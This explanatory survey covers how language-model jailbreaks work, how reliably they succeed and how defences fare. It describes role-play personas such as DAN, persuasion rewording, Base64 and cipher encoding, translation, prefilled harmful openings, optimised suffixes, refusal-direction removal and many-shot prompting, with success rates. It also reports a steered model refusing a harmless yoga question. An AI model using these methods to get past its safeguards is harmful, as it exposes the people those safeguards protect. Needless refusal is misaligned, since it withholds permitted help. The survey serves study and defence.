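# Bypassing harmful-content restrictions in language models: how it works, how reliably, how harmful the results are, and whether bypasses transfer between models

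## What are language models restricted from producing, and what counts as a bypass?

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models, and their developers restrict what the models may produce. Developers enforce these restrictions with safeguards, which are technical measures trained into the model or placed around it. A jailbreak, or bypass, is an input or series of inputs that gets a model to produce content its safeguards are meant to prevent.

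Each developer writes its own list of prohibited content, but the lists overlap a good deal. A fairly typical one comes from MLCommons, a consortium that builds shared tests for AI systems. It includes violent crimes, indiscriminate weapons, breaches of privacy, hate, sexual content and specialised advice (Goel, Parrish and colleagues, 2025, *AILuminate Security*). Developers have put the most effort into guarding against bioweapons and offensive hacking, according to *AI Security Leaderboard*, a technical report from the research nonprofit FAR.AI (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026). In 2025 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each strengthened the safeguards on new models because they could not rule out through their own tests that the models would help someone make a biological weapon (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025, *Second Key Update*, an instalment of the International AI Safety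 Report).

It is not always clear which answers a restriction covers, and anyone counting bypasses has to settle that first. A request can be harmful because of the information it seeks, or only because of the purpose the user states. Timm and colleagues give the example of a question about getting a gun to shoot into a crowd, which without the stated purpose is a question about getting a gun. For their tests, they wrote 180 requests meant to be harmful because of the information they sought, and two experts rated each one. The experts mostly agreed, but less so on chemistry and explosives, where dangerous procedures overlap with those used in industry and teaching.

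### How a model writes, and how it learns to refuse

A model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given all the text so far, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one of the likely tokens, appends it and runs the computation again, until a token that marks the end of the answer comes up. The probability of a whole answer y₁, …, yₙ to a prompt x is therefore a product of single steps:

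p(y₁, …, yₙ | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

A language model generates a refusal, a response that declines a request, the same way it generates any other text. Training can make a refusal very probable after a harmful request, but it does not add a rule that guarantees one.

NIST (2025), the US standards institute, describes the usual training sequence, using OpenAI's InstructGPT as an example. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token across a huge and uneven body of internet text. Supervised fine-tuning repeats this prediction task on a much smaller set of ideal assistant answers. People then compare alternative answers, and the developer uses their choices to train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answer people would prefer. In the last stage, the language model generates answers to prompts, and training adjusts its parameters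 to favour answers that the reward model scores highly. This use of human preferences is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

Models learn to refuse in the later stages of training. The ideal answers they learn from include refusals of harmful requests, and human raters rank those refusals above compliant answers. Developers also use adversarial training, in which they attack their own model and then train it to refuse the attacks that worked. Models don't always refuse outright, so an answer that opens helpfully doesn't prove that a jailbreak worked. For example, under OpenAI's "safe completions" approach, as The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?* describes it, a question about building explosives gets a list of licensed pyrotechnicians and a safety lecture.

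None of this reliably removes what the model learned in pre-training. NIST describes the later training stages as a way to curb harmful outputs, and notes that attackers can target those stages to recover the underlying capability. Developers can instead remove dangerous material from the pre-training data, though the datasets are so large that some of it probably remains. Bengio and colleagues judge this filtering more promising against complex harms, such as help with weapons development, than against simple ones, such as offensive text. They also note that human feedback can be inconsistent or wrong, which limits what RLHF can teach.

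### The layers of a deployed system

The developer's policy comes first and defines what the technical layers have to catch, though the document blocks nothing by itself. The first technical layer is refusal training. A system prompt often supplements it with standing instructions that the developer, or a company building on the model, places before the user's text.

Classifiers are separate models that screen a language model's inputs and outputs and can block a response. An input classifier checks the request, and an output classifier checks the answer. Other classifiers check the model's internal activity or its chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning some models write out before they answer. Bengio and colleagues warn that if developers use what they find in the chain of thought as training feedback, the model may learn to conceal the suspicious steps and still produce the undesired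 output.

Account monitoring tracks a user's behaviour over time as well as individual answers. The developer can log requests, flag abnormal activity and call in a human reviewer, so a person who sends two hundred versions of one forbidden request leaves a record even if the last version succeeds. The record also helps developers repair the weakness. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) write that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they learn of it.

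Bengio and colleagues compare layered safeguards to slices of Swiss cheese, where a solid part of one slice covers a hole in another. This protection fails where the holes line up. If refusal training and an output classifier each missed one harmful request in ten, and missed them independently, one in a hundred would get through both. The misses are no longer independent when an attacker designs an input to defeat both layers at once. Bengio and colleagues also cite research in which attacks designed for each layer in turn got past several layers.

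Most of these layers disappear when the developer publishes the weights. Anyone can download an open-weight model's parameters, and whoever runs the model controls how it runs, including its system prompt. The classifiers and account monitoring ran on the developer's servers, and users of a downloaded copy do not have to run them. The policy may survive as licence terms, but the developer cannot see who breaks them. Only the layers built into the weights remain, which are the refusal training and any gaps in knowledge left by data filtering.

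Users of an open model can even remove its refusals through further training, which NIST calls fine-tuning circumvention. Developers have tried "unlearning" methods meant to make a model resist such changes, but Bengio and colleagues report that other researchers have reversed them with fewer than 100 training examples. Filtering the pre-training data holds up better. Fine-tuning a model to remove refusals is not a jailbreak as defined here, because it changes the model and needs no special input, although the resulting harmful text may be the same. The difference between open and closed models matters more as the gap in their capabilities narrows. In November 2025, Bengio and colleagues put that gap at less than a year.

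### One jailbreak, a universal one and a transferred one

Sources disagree on whether a jailbreak has to succeed. NIST defines it as an attack "intended to circumvent restrictions placed on model outputs", and Goel and colleagues define it similarly. FAR.AI's announcement of its leaderboard, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), uses the word only for a technique that gets past the safeguards. The second definition is better for measurement because the first includes attacks that never work. Here, "jailbreak" means an input that succeeds, and one that fails is called an attempt.

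For example, a restaurant chain might forbid the cooking assistant on its website to reveal the recipe for the house sauce. A customer asks for the recipe, and the assistant refuses. If she then wraps the request in an unusual framing and the assistant prints the recipe, that counts as one successful jailbreak.

The chain also guards thirty-nine other recipes, and the customer tries the same framing on each, changing only the name of the dish. If it works for most of the forty, she has a universal jailbreak, one that succeeds across most harmful requests in a domain, rather than a one-off that works for little besides the sauce. Studies define "most" differently. Timm and colleagues require an attack success rate, here the share of harmful requests on which the jailbreak works, above 75% in at least one of their five domains. The customer would need at least thirty-one of the forty recipes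 to meet that threshold.

In *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies of the UK AI Security Institute instead describes a universal jailbreak as one that lets a user carry out a harmful process that takes many exchanges with the model, with accurate information throughout. This may well be harder, because a framing that gets a model to answer four-fifths of a list of separate questions could still fail halfway through a long project.

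The customer then visits a rival chain, whose assistant runs on another company's model. She pastes in the same framing and gets the rival's sauce recipe. Her jailbreak has transferred from the source model, where she found it, to the target model. Universality is a separate property from transfer, since her framing might extract all forty recipes from the first chain's assistant and none from the second's. "Transfer" can also mean, more loosely, that the idea behind a jailbreak works on another model even if the exact wording does not. Timm and colleagues expect exact copies of public jailbreaks to work less well, because providers patch the ones that circulate widely, so the team rewords them while keeping the underlying mechanism.

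### What is not a jailbreak

Suppose the customer had simply asked for the sauce and the assistant had printed the recipe. The safeguards would have failed, but nobody would have bypassed them. Goel and colleagues keep the two apart by running their hazard prompts twice, once plain and once under attack, and subtracting:

resilience gap = share of safe responses without attack − share of safe responses under attack

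If an assistant answers safely 90% of the time when asked plainly and 70% of the time under attack, the attack lowers its rate of safe answers by 20 percentage points. A tester who skips the plain requests attributes to the attack failures that would have happened anyway. Timm and colleagues also tested models without a jailbreak, and every model declined almost every request in chemistry and explosives, the domains where their experts had disagreed.

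Prompt injection, in the sense used here, is a different problem, in which someone hides instructions in material that the model reads. For example, a customer asks an assistant to summarise a page of restaurant reviews, where someone has planted a line telling any AI system to recommend a competitor. If the assistant does so, the customer is the victim of the attack, though the text she receives may be harmless. NIST attributes the weakness to language models receiving data and instructions through the same channel.

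Sources define "prompt injection" and "jailbreaking" differently. The programmer Simon Willison, who objected early to mixing the two terms, uses prompt injection for attacks on applications that join a developer's trusted prompt to untrusted text, and jailbreaking for attempts to subvert the safety filters built into the model (Willison, 2024, reproduced in maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions*). Goel and colleagues treat jailbreaking as a special case of prompt injection in which the user writes the input. NIST calls prompt injection through hidden instructions "indirect" and classes jailbreaks as direct prompting attacks. Bengio and colleagues use "prompt injection" for inputs designed to circumvent safeguards. A published success rate for prompt injection may therefore describe jailbreaks, hijacked assistants or a mixture, and readers need the details of the test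 to tell which.

An ordinary wrong answer is not a bypass. If the assistant gives the wrong oven temperature for a cake, nobody attacked it and no restriction covered the answer. *Jailbreaking LLMs & VLMs* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes such errors, usually called hallucinations, from jailbreaks by intent and by what triggers them. Elsewhere, the same survey calls jailbreaking a "structural hallucination", which is misleading because a jailbreak can produce accurate text. A jailbreak attempt can also cause a hallucination. In response to a cleverly framed request for a secret sauce recipe, the assistant may make one up. A judge (the person, rule or model that decides whether a response counts as a success) without access to the real recipe could easily score the invented one as a successful bypass.

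### From role-play prompts to guarded models

Chen and colleagues trace the word "jailbreak" to 2007, when hackers began to remove the restrictions on the first iPhone. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, users began to share role-play prompts that cast the model as a character free of its rules. The best known was DAN, short for "Do Anything Now". Corin (2023), in *LLM Prompt Injection*, recalled that the first successful attempts were straightforward and guessed that OpenAI was responding by changing its prompt and filtering the output. In July 2023 researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and elsewhere automated the search for attack strings. Schneier (2023), in *Automatically Finding Prompt Injection Attacks*, relayed their success rates, including 87.9% on GPT-3.5, 66% on PaLM-2, 53.6% on GPT-4 and 2.1% on Claude-2. Testing also became more organised. Davies's team worked with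 OpenAI on GPT-5 and with Anthropic on red-teaming, the authorised attempt to break a system's safeguards in order to find weaknesses. *STACK*, by McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues, describes the layered defences that both companies had by then put around their leading models. Google DeepMind had pledged to do the same. In July 2026 Timm and colleagues ran 1,500 prepared jailbreaks against four companies' flagship models. They found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, but hundreds each for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

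## Why does a model trained to refuse sometimes comply?

Training makes a refusal the most probable answer to a harmful request, and a jailbreak makes it improbable again. Some researchers study how this happens by changing one part of a prompt at a time and comparing the answers. Others examine the numbers a model computes while producing an answer. This requires access to the model's parameters, so most of this work uses open-weight models. The resulting explanations overlap, and none is generally accepted. The most prominent one comes from *Jailbroken* (2023), but *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still called the reasons for these failures "insufficiently understood."

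### Two causes proposed in 2023

Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, proposed two causes, one of which they called competing objectives. Developers train a chat model to predict text, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, and a prompt can make these aims conflict. For example, a customer might ask the restaurant assistant for the sauce recipe it must not reveal, and tell it to begin its answer with a cheerful phrase of agreement. That instruction is harmless, but if the assistant follows it, a refusal is no longer the most plausible next sentence, because in ordinary text people rarely refuse something they have just agreed to.

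To test this, Wei and colleagues gave GPT-4 32 harmful requests drawn from the developers' red-teaming. They counted any answer that addressed the request as a success, even if it was inaccurate. With an agreeable opening, GPT-4 answered 22% of the requests, compared with 6% with a neutral greeting and 3% with no jailbreak. Telling the model to avoid the usual phrases of refusal worked on 25% of requests, but reversing those rules to encourage apologies worked on none.

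So the content of the added instruction mattered, not just its presence. But the samples are small, and the results for the agreeable opening and the greeting differ by only five requests. The agreeable opening also never worked on Anthropic's Claude v1.3.

The other proposed cause is mismatched generalisation. Pre-training covers far more kinds of text than safety training does, so a model can learn to follow requests in a form that its safety training never included. Wei and colleagues tested this with Base64, a standard way of writing computer data as letters, digits and a few symbols. GPT-4 answered 34% of their encoded harmful requests, and Claude v1.3 answered 38%. GPT-3.5 Turbo, a less capable model, answered only 3% because it could not read the encoding. Most of its other responses were neither refusals nor answers, and it failed on harmless encoded requests too.

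That jailbreak also asked for an encoded answer. When the researchers encoded the request but let GPT-4 reply in plain text, the success rate fell to 9%, so unfamiliar input can't fully explain why the jailbreak worked. Wei and colleagues inferred that what the model has already written in its answer also affects whether it goes on to refuse.

They doubted that larger models would solve either problem. OpenAI's training method for InstructGPT penalises a model for drifting too far from its pre-trained version while teaching it to refuse, so a larger model trained the same way would have the same conflict. Greater ability could make mismatched generalisation worse, because each new skill gives people another way to make a request. They argued that safeguards need to be as sophisticated as the model they protect, since a classifier that can't read Base64 can't flag a request written in it.

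Training against known jailbreaks did not stop other jailbreaks from working either. Claude v1.3 refused every role-play jailbreak in the study, and there is evidence that Anthropic had trained it to. Yet for each of the 32 requests, at least one of the other techniques worked.

Wei and colleagues described their confirmation as indirect because they could observe only the answers of those models, which date from the spring of 2023. Researchers are still working with the same two causes. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) tests mismatched generalisation by combining techniques that a model resists individually, on the hypothesis that its safety training did not cover the combination. The 2023 results already suggested this, since the strongest combination worked on 94% of the requests to GPT-4, while simple techniques used alone mostly worked on fewer than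 half.

### Why the first few words matter so much

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) argues that safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of a response and leaves the rest nearly unchanged. The paper calls this shallow safety alignment.

Their evidence comes from comparing a chat model with its base model, the version that has had only pre-training. They took 330 harmful requests and paired each with a harmful answer. Both models received a request and the first few tokens of its harmful answer, and the researchers compared the probabilities the two models gave to every possible next token. Then they moved one token along and compared again. The measure at position k is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

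D(k) = Σᵥ p_chat(v) × log [ p_chat(v) / p_base(v) ]

The sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary, and both probabilities depend on the request and the k − 1 answer tokens before that position. The divergence is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities. Suppose there were only two possible tokens, one that starts a refusal and one that starts an answer. If the chat model gives them 98% and 2% and the base model gives them 20% and 80%, the divergence is about 1.48. If at a later position the chat model gives two tokens 55% and 45% and the base model gives them 50% and 50%, the divergence is about 0.005.

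For both Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B, small open-weight models from Meta and Google, the safety-trained model's predictions diverged from those of a model with no safety training far more over the first few tokens of a harmful answer than later on. Once the harmful answer was under way, the two models' predictions were close.

Qi and colleagues also tested the reverse by making base models begin their answers with a refusal. Without a refusal phrase supplied, the Llama base model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests. With a short one, the rate dropped to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the phrase. The rate for Gemma's base model fell from 85.4% to between 1.0% and 14.1%. A model can therefore look almost as safe as a fully trained one if it has learned little more than how to start a refusal. The chat version of Llama started with one of two stock refusal phrases in 96.1% of cases.

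The training methods described earlier make this shortcut likely. People who write ideal answers for supervised fine-tuning don't start a dangerous recipe and then refuse to finish it. In reinforcement learning, if the model nearly always opens with a refusal, training has little chance to penalise what it would write after a harmful opening.

Since the probability of an answer is a product of single steps, the first token of a harmful answer h₁, h₂, …, hₙ to a request x can be split off from the rest:

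p(h | x) = p(h₁ | x) × p(h₂, …, hₙ | x, h₁)

Training can bring the whole product close to zero by shrinking only p(h₁ | x). If an attacker supplies h₁, that factor drops out, and the rest of the answer may be as probable as it was before safety training. Qi and colleagues tested this by supplying the opening tokens of harmful answers to the chat version of Llama. The model continued harmfully in 42.1% of cases when given five tokens and in 57.0% when given forty.

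As a remedy, the researchers trained the chat model to recover after starting a harmful answer. They fine-tuned it on 256 examples, each built from a harmful request, a harmful answer and a refusal. The refusal came immediately half the time and otherwise followed up to 100 tokens of the harmful answer. They mixed in ordinary requests to keep the model helpful. The table gives the attack success rate, which here is the share of harmful requests that drew a harmful answer, as judged by GPT-4 in the researchers' standard evaluation.

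| Attack on Llama-2-7B-Chat | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| First 5 tokens of a harmful answer supplied | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| First 40 tokens supplied | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Optimised suffix, HEx-PHI requests | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Optimised suffix, AdvBench requests | 65.6% | 19.0% |
| Varied sampling settings, HEx-PHI requests | 54.9% | 11.3% |
| Varied sampling settings, MaliciousInstruct requests | 84.3% | 1.0% |

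HEx-PHI, AdvBench and MaliciousInstruct are sets of harmful test requests. The remedy nearly stopped the attack it directly trained the model to resist, but optimised suffixes, which are strings that a program finds by trial and adds to the end of a request, still worked on almost one request in five. The model became slightly less helpful, as its share of wins in comparisons with an older OpenAI model fell from 51.8% to 49.5%.

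The remedy also left the model open to further training on harmful examples. Before the remedy, six training steps on 100 such examples had raised the rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 87.9%. In a separate experiment, Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the original model on harmful examples under a constraint that kept its first five tokens especially close to their original probabilities. The attack then succeeded 4.6% of the time, against 88.9% without the constraint. This is good evidence that much of the refusal behaviour depends on the opening tokens. The constraint helps as a defence only where the developer controls the fine-tuning, because someone who downloads the model can leave the constraint out.

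*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) suggests that the shallowness depends on the training method. It compared a staged training method with standard direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Between positions 20 and 100 of a response, the staged method raised the mean suppression of unsafe tokens from 3.3 to 9.0, averaged over three models. The staged models were also better at resisting supplied response openings.

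### Refusal as a direction

At each token, a model holds a long list of numbers called activations, which every layer of the network updates. One can treat the list as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, and a direction is then a particular way of moving through that space. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked for one that controlled refusal. They ran 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions through each model, averaged the activations for each group at a given layer and token, and subtracted:

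r = mean activation on harmful instructions − mean activation on harmless instructions

If a model had only two activations, averaging (3, 1) on harmful instructions and (1, 1) on harmless ones, the difference of means would be (2, 0), so the direction would lie along the first activation. Removing the direction would set the first activation to zero and leave the second unchanged, while adding it would raise the first by two.

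Arditi and colleagues tested both removing and adding the direction in 13 open chat models with between 1.8 billion and 72 billion parameters. The unmodified models refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests. Removing the direction at every layer and token made them refuse far less often and give unsafe answers. Adding it made them refuse harmless requests. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. The direction therefore affects whether a model refuses, rather than only accompanying refusals.

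It did not account for every refusal. The researchers built the removal into the models' parameters and tested the edited models on 159 harmful requests. Llama-2 7B complied with 79.9% of them without a system prompt, but with only 22.6% under its default system prompt, which contains safety guidelines. Alibaba's Qwen 7B complied with more than 70% either way. The edit barely changed general ability. For the largest model in each family, scores on three standard tests of knowledge and reasoning moved by at most 1.5 percentage points.

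Jailbreaks, in the sense used here, change only the input, so it matters whether an input alone can have the same effect as editing the model. Arditi and colleagues tested this with one optimised suffix on the smallest Qwen model. With the suffix attached, harmful requests activated the refusal direction about as weakly as harmless requests did, while random suffixes of the same length made little difference. The suffix also shifted the attention of key components that carry information between tokens away from the harmful request and towards itself. This mechanism is plausible, but the evidence comes from only one suffix on one model.

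Later papers have used the direction well beyond the original tests, which were in English, as *Minionese* (2026) points out. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) extracted it from the newer Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B by comparing refused prompts with answered ones. The paper used it to study why models refuse less when they must reply with a single letter. That drop in refusals also fits the shallow account, because a one-letter answer has no room for the opening of a refusal.

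Refusal appears to be controlled by more than one direction. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues, 2025) searched for directions by optimisation instead of averaging, and found whole cones of directions that can control refusal. A cone here is the set of all mixtures λ₁b₁ + … + λₙbₙ of basis directions b₁, …, bₙ in which no weight is negative and at least one is above zero. The paper reports cones with up to five dimensions in every model tested from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families, although more of the sampled directions worked poorly in higher dimensions.

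The directions in a cone could still all reflect one mechanism. Directions at right angles to each other are not necessarily independent, because removing one at an early layer can weaken the other at later layers, as Wollschläger and colleagues observed. They therefore used a stricter test, in which removing either direction must leave the strength of the other unchanged at every layer. Several directions approximately passed. In Gemma 2 2B, removing more of these directions together produced more harmful answers, and removing four or more was more effective than removing the single difference-of-means direction.

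Inputs can affect these directions too. A suffix optimised partly to suppress one of them jailbroke the model 36% of the time. But the researchers optimised all their directions towards the same target answers, so the mechanisms may be less distinct than they appear.

Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, offer a good explanation of why a single direction worked so well in 2024 even though there are several. They computed separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of harmful requests, of incomplete questions and of tasks beyond a model's abilities. Most pairs had a cosine similarity between 0.4 and 0.6, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. Yet adding any of the 11 had nearly the same effect, raising refusals of harmful and harmless prompts together. The choice of direction changed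 how the model refused, such as by citing a policy or asking for missing information.

Removing the safety direction had a less uniform effect. It ended most safety refusals, but the models still declined roughly 30% to 50% of the requests that called for refusal on other grounds. A single direction can therefore turn safety refusals on or off without being the whole mechanism of refusal.

### Harmfulness and refusal inside the model

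Arditi and colleagues did not determine what the direction they found represents, and noted that it might be harm or danger instead of refusal. The difference matters for jailbreaks because a model might comply either when its activations don't mark the request as harmful or even when they do.

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found a way to tell these apart. Chat software adds a few fixed tokens after the user's text to mark its end. The researchers compared activations at the last token of the request with those at the last of these fixed tokens, in two Llama models and one Qwen model of 7 to 8 billion parameters. They focused on harmful requests the models had accepted and harmless ones they had refused.

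At the end of the request, the activations for harmful requests that the model accepted resembled those for other harmful requests. At the end of the fixed tokens, they resembled those for harmless requests that the model had answered. Harmless requests that the model wrongly refused showed the opposite pattern. The activations therefore separated requests mainly by harmfulness at the first point and mainly by refusal at the second. Removing the fixed tokens also lowered the refusal rate on harmful requests, from 96.0% to 58.9% in Llama 3 8B and from 98.0% to 81.3% in the Qwen model.

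A causal test supports the separation between harmfulness and refusal. Zhao and colleagues took harmless requests, such as how to "kill the lights" in a room, and added a question asking whether the request could cause harm, to which the correct answer is no. Pushing the model's activations along the harmfulness direction tended to change the answer to yes, while pushing them along the refusal direction still produced a no. If the two directions represented the same thing, they should have had the same effect on the answer.

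Zhao and colleagues also tested optimised suffixes, persuasive rewording and ready-made jailbreak templates. Some of these jailbreaks lowered the refusal signal while the activations still marked the request as harmful. Fine-tuning a model to accept harmful requests also left the harmfulness signal mostly intact. They used this signal to build a detector that performed as well as or better than Llama Guard 3 8B, a separate classifier made to detect harmful content.

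*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that a model's internal signal of harm grows stronger as a harmful response gets longer. Researchers can detect the signal clearly only when they insert the tokens that normally mark the start of the assistant's turn. It is much less clear in the tokens of the answer itself. Shallow safety training may therefore leave the model with information about harm that has little influence on the next token.

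In *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace*, Kadali and Papalexakis (2026) looked for traces of jailbreak prompts in the activations of eight open models with at most 8 billion parameters. Three were base models (GPT-J, Llama 3.1 and Mistral), three were instruction-tuned models, one was a Llama 3.1 with its refusals removed, and one was Mamba2, which uses a different architecture. They compressed each prompt's activations at each layer into 20 numbers and trained a small classifier to separate jailbreak prompts from benign ones. They chart F1 scores by layer instead of reporting a single detection rate. F1 combines missed jailbreaks and false alarms into a score between 0 and 1. The scores were consistently high in all eight models, often from the early layers.

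This result is harder to interpret because the classifier could also separate the prompts in base models, which have had no refusal training for a jailbreak to defeat. It may be detecting the unusual style of jailbreak prompts, such as their role-play framing, rather than the failure of a safeguard. Kadali and Papalexakis caution that a layer where the prompts separate well does not necessarily cause the jailbreak.

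They also tried using the traces as a defence on the Llama model without refusals. Skipping the layers with the strongest traces blocked 78 of 100 jailbreak prompts and preserved normal answers to 94 of 100 benign ones. Skipping only the attention components blocked 61 and preserved 92. These figures measure blocking rather than detection, and they include garbled or cut-off text as a successful block. Most of the 22 prompts that still worked assigned the model a persona. The tests included no optimised suffixes, so they don't show how well the method would work against an attacker who designs inputs to hide the trace.

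### Testing the explanations against each other

Several of these explanations predict the same failures. If an attacker gets a model to begin its answer by agreeing, the competing-objectives account says that the model's training on ordinary text favours continuing, and the shallow-alignment account says that safety training has changed little beyond that point. Optimised suffixes fit both accounts, since the search for a suffix usually aims for an agreeable opening. They also fit the refusal-direction account, since the one suffix that Arditi and colleagues examined suppressed that direction. The success of these attacks therefore can't show which explanation is right. More than one may be, because competing objectives concern what training rewards, shallow alignment concerns where in the answer training has its effect, and refusal directions concern how the model implements what it learned.

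Encoded requests could help distinguish the two causes that Wei and colleagues proposed, mismatched generalisation and competing objectives. If safety training does not extend to Base64, which would be mismatched generalisation, the activations at the end of an encoded request may carry only a weak harmfulness signal. If the cause is competing objectives, that signal should stay strong while the refusal signal drops. Zhao and colleagues found this second pattern for some jailbreaks, which favours competing objectives in those cases, but none of the three types they tested relied on encoding. Running their measurement on encoded requests would test mismatched generalisation fairly directly.

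The best remedy also depends on which explanation is right. Training a model to return to refusing partway through an answer should help against attacks that supply the answer's opening words, and it did. There is less reason to expect this training to help against requests written in an unfamiliar encoding, unless the training examples include that encoding. A detector that reads the model's harmfulness signal should catch jailbreaks that leave the signal in place but miss those that prevent it from forming.

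Mismatched generalisation is the only explanation that clearly predicts that new abilities will bring new weaknesses. GPT-4's weakness to requests encoded in Base64 fits that prediction, but developers can widen safety training as abilities grow. The flagship models Timm and colleagues tested also differed widely in how well they resisted attacks, so ability alone does not determine how easy a model is to bypass. Those differences can't be attributed to refusal training alone, because companies also put classifiers around their models.

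Almost all the evidence about models' internals comes from small open-weight models. The main experiments on shallow training used models of about 7 billion parameters, and the experiments on separate harmfulness and refusal signals used models of 7 to 8 billion. Wollschläger and colleagues tested models of up to 14 billion. The single-direction tests included models of up to 72 billion, but the analysis of how a suffix suppresses that direction used a model of 1.8 billion. Wei and colleagues tested the leading proprietary models of the time, but without access to their internals. Size may well matter, since larger models in the Qwen 2.5 family supported refusal cones with more dimensions.

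## What kinds of bypass are there?

*SoK* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a review of published research, lists 34 ways to bypass a model's safeguards and sorts them into seven groups. For 28 of them, an attacker only has to send text to the model and read its replies. Some groups describe a weakness in the model, such as thin safety training in rarer languages, while others describe how the attacker finds the prompt, such as having another model write it. These groups can overlap, because a prompt written by another model may still work through role-play. It is therefore clearer to sort bypasses by the weakness they use and to treat automated search as a way of finding them.

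Xu and colleagues also ran 13 of the methods against ten models released between 2023 and 2025, using harmful requests from the public HarmBench set. Their attack success rate is the share of jailbreak prompts that worked. They then tested several defences on two small open models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B. They measured how much each defence lowered the attack success rate as a percentage of the original rate, so a fall from 60% to 40% counts as a 33% reduction.

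### Reframing the request

The oldest jailbreaks leave the request in plain language and change what it appears to be for. The user gives the model a persona without rules, sets the request in a story or claims some authority. Chen and colleagues describe a version that nests one fictional world inside another. These jailbreaks rely mainly on competing objectives, because developers train a model to follow instructions and stay in character as well as to refuse harmful requests. They also exploit the model's inability to check who is asking, since a nurse and a poisoner can ask the same question about a drug.

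Anyone with a chat window can try to bypass a model's restrictions by rewording a request. *Building Safe GenAI Applications* (2025) describes an automated version in which a second model rewrites the request using a catalogue of human persuasion techniques. When Xu and colleagues tested this method, it worked on 62.5% of attempts against GPT-3.5 Turbo, 15% against Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 10% against OpenAI's o1-mini. It worked on 66% of attempts against Alibaba's Qwen3-235B, which is newer than the other three models.

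Developers can train a model on framed requests, and Claude v1.3 already refused every role-play jailbreak that Wei and colleagues tried in 2023. Screening prompts with a separate classifier is less reliable. Meta's Llama Guard reduced the success of persuasive rewording by only about a third on both small models. A detector that uses the model's internal activations stopped it completely, though the prompts weren't designed to evade that detector.

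### Changing the form of the request

An attacker can also keep a request's meaning but change how it is written. Common methods are to encode the request, translate it into a language with little safety training data, or draw a word with typed characters. Another is to present the request as an unfinished document or program whose missing part is the harmful content. These methods mainly exploit mismatched generalisation, meaning that the model can read the new form but its safety training covered it poorly. Unfinished documents also exploit the model's pre-training, in which it learned to continue whatever text it was given. All of these methods need only ordinary chat access.

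Wei and colleagues predicted that more capable models would be vulnerable to more of these disguises, and results for ciphers partly support this. The cipher method that Xu and colleagues tested worked on 9.5% of attempts against GPT-3.5 Turbo, 42.5% against Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 50% against Qwen3-235B. But it almost never worked on o1-mini and worked on 68% of attempts against the small Mistral model, so capability is not the only factor. Translation mostly became less effective against newer models, working on 68.5% of attempts against GPT-3.5 Turbo but 17% or fewer against o1-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Developers may have extended safety training to more languages, which is easier than covering every possible cipher.

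No single defence worked well against every disguise. The activation detector blocked the cipher method completely on both small models, but it reduced the success of translated requests by only 20% on Mistral and 49% on Llama. Llama Guard was better against translation, reducing success by 87% on Mistral and 72% on Llama, but inconsistent against ciphers, where the reductions were 90% and 22%. An output classifier can help when the request is disguised but the answer is in plain text.

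### Filling the context with examples

In many-shot jailbreaking, the attacker writes a long fake conversation in which an assistant answers one harmful question after another, then puts the real request at the end. The fake answers teach the model to comply through in-context learning, in which a model picks up a task from examples in its prompt without any change to its parameters. For example, if a prompt lists English sentences with their French translations, the model will translate the next sentence too.

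*Many-shot Jailbreaking* (Anil, Durmus et al., 2024) tested this on Claude 2.0 with up to 256 examples. Five examples had no effect on requests involving violence, deception, discrimination or regulated goods, but 256 worked consistently. In a separate test, about 128 examples were enough to make Claude 2.0, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B claim malign personality traits.

A success rate can stay at zero while an attack is getting closer to working. Anil and colleagues therefore also measured the probability of a harmful answer, and found that it followed a power law:

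−E[log p(harmful answer | n examples)] = C × n^(−α) + K

The left side is an average over requests. It is large when harmful answers are improbable and falls towards zero as they become certain. C sets the starting level, α sets how quickly extra examples lower it, and K is the floor, however many examples are added. If C is 10, α is 0.5 and K is zero, the left side is 5 with 4 examples, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 0.7%. The probability rises to about 29% with 64 examples and about 54% with 256.

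The formula also shows why further training did not solve the problem. Anil and colleagues trained models to give harmless responses to many-shot prompts, which raised C but left α largely unchanged. If C doubled in the invented case above, an attacker would need 1,024 examples instead of 256 to reach the same probability. That might be enough protection if prompts had to stay short. But Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024) reports that the longest prompts models accept grew from about 4,000 tokens at the start of 2023 to a million or more in some models just over a year later.

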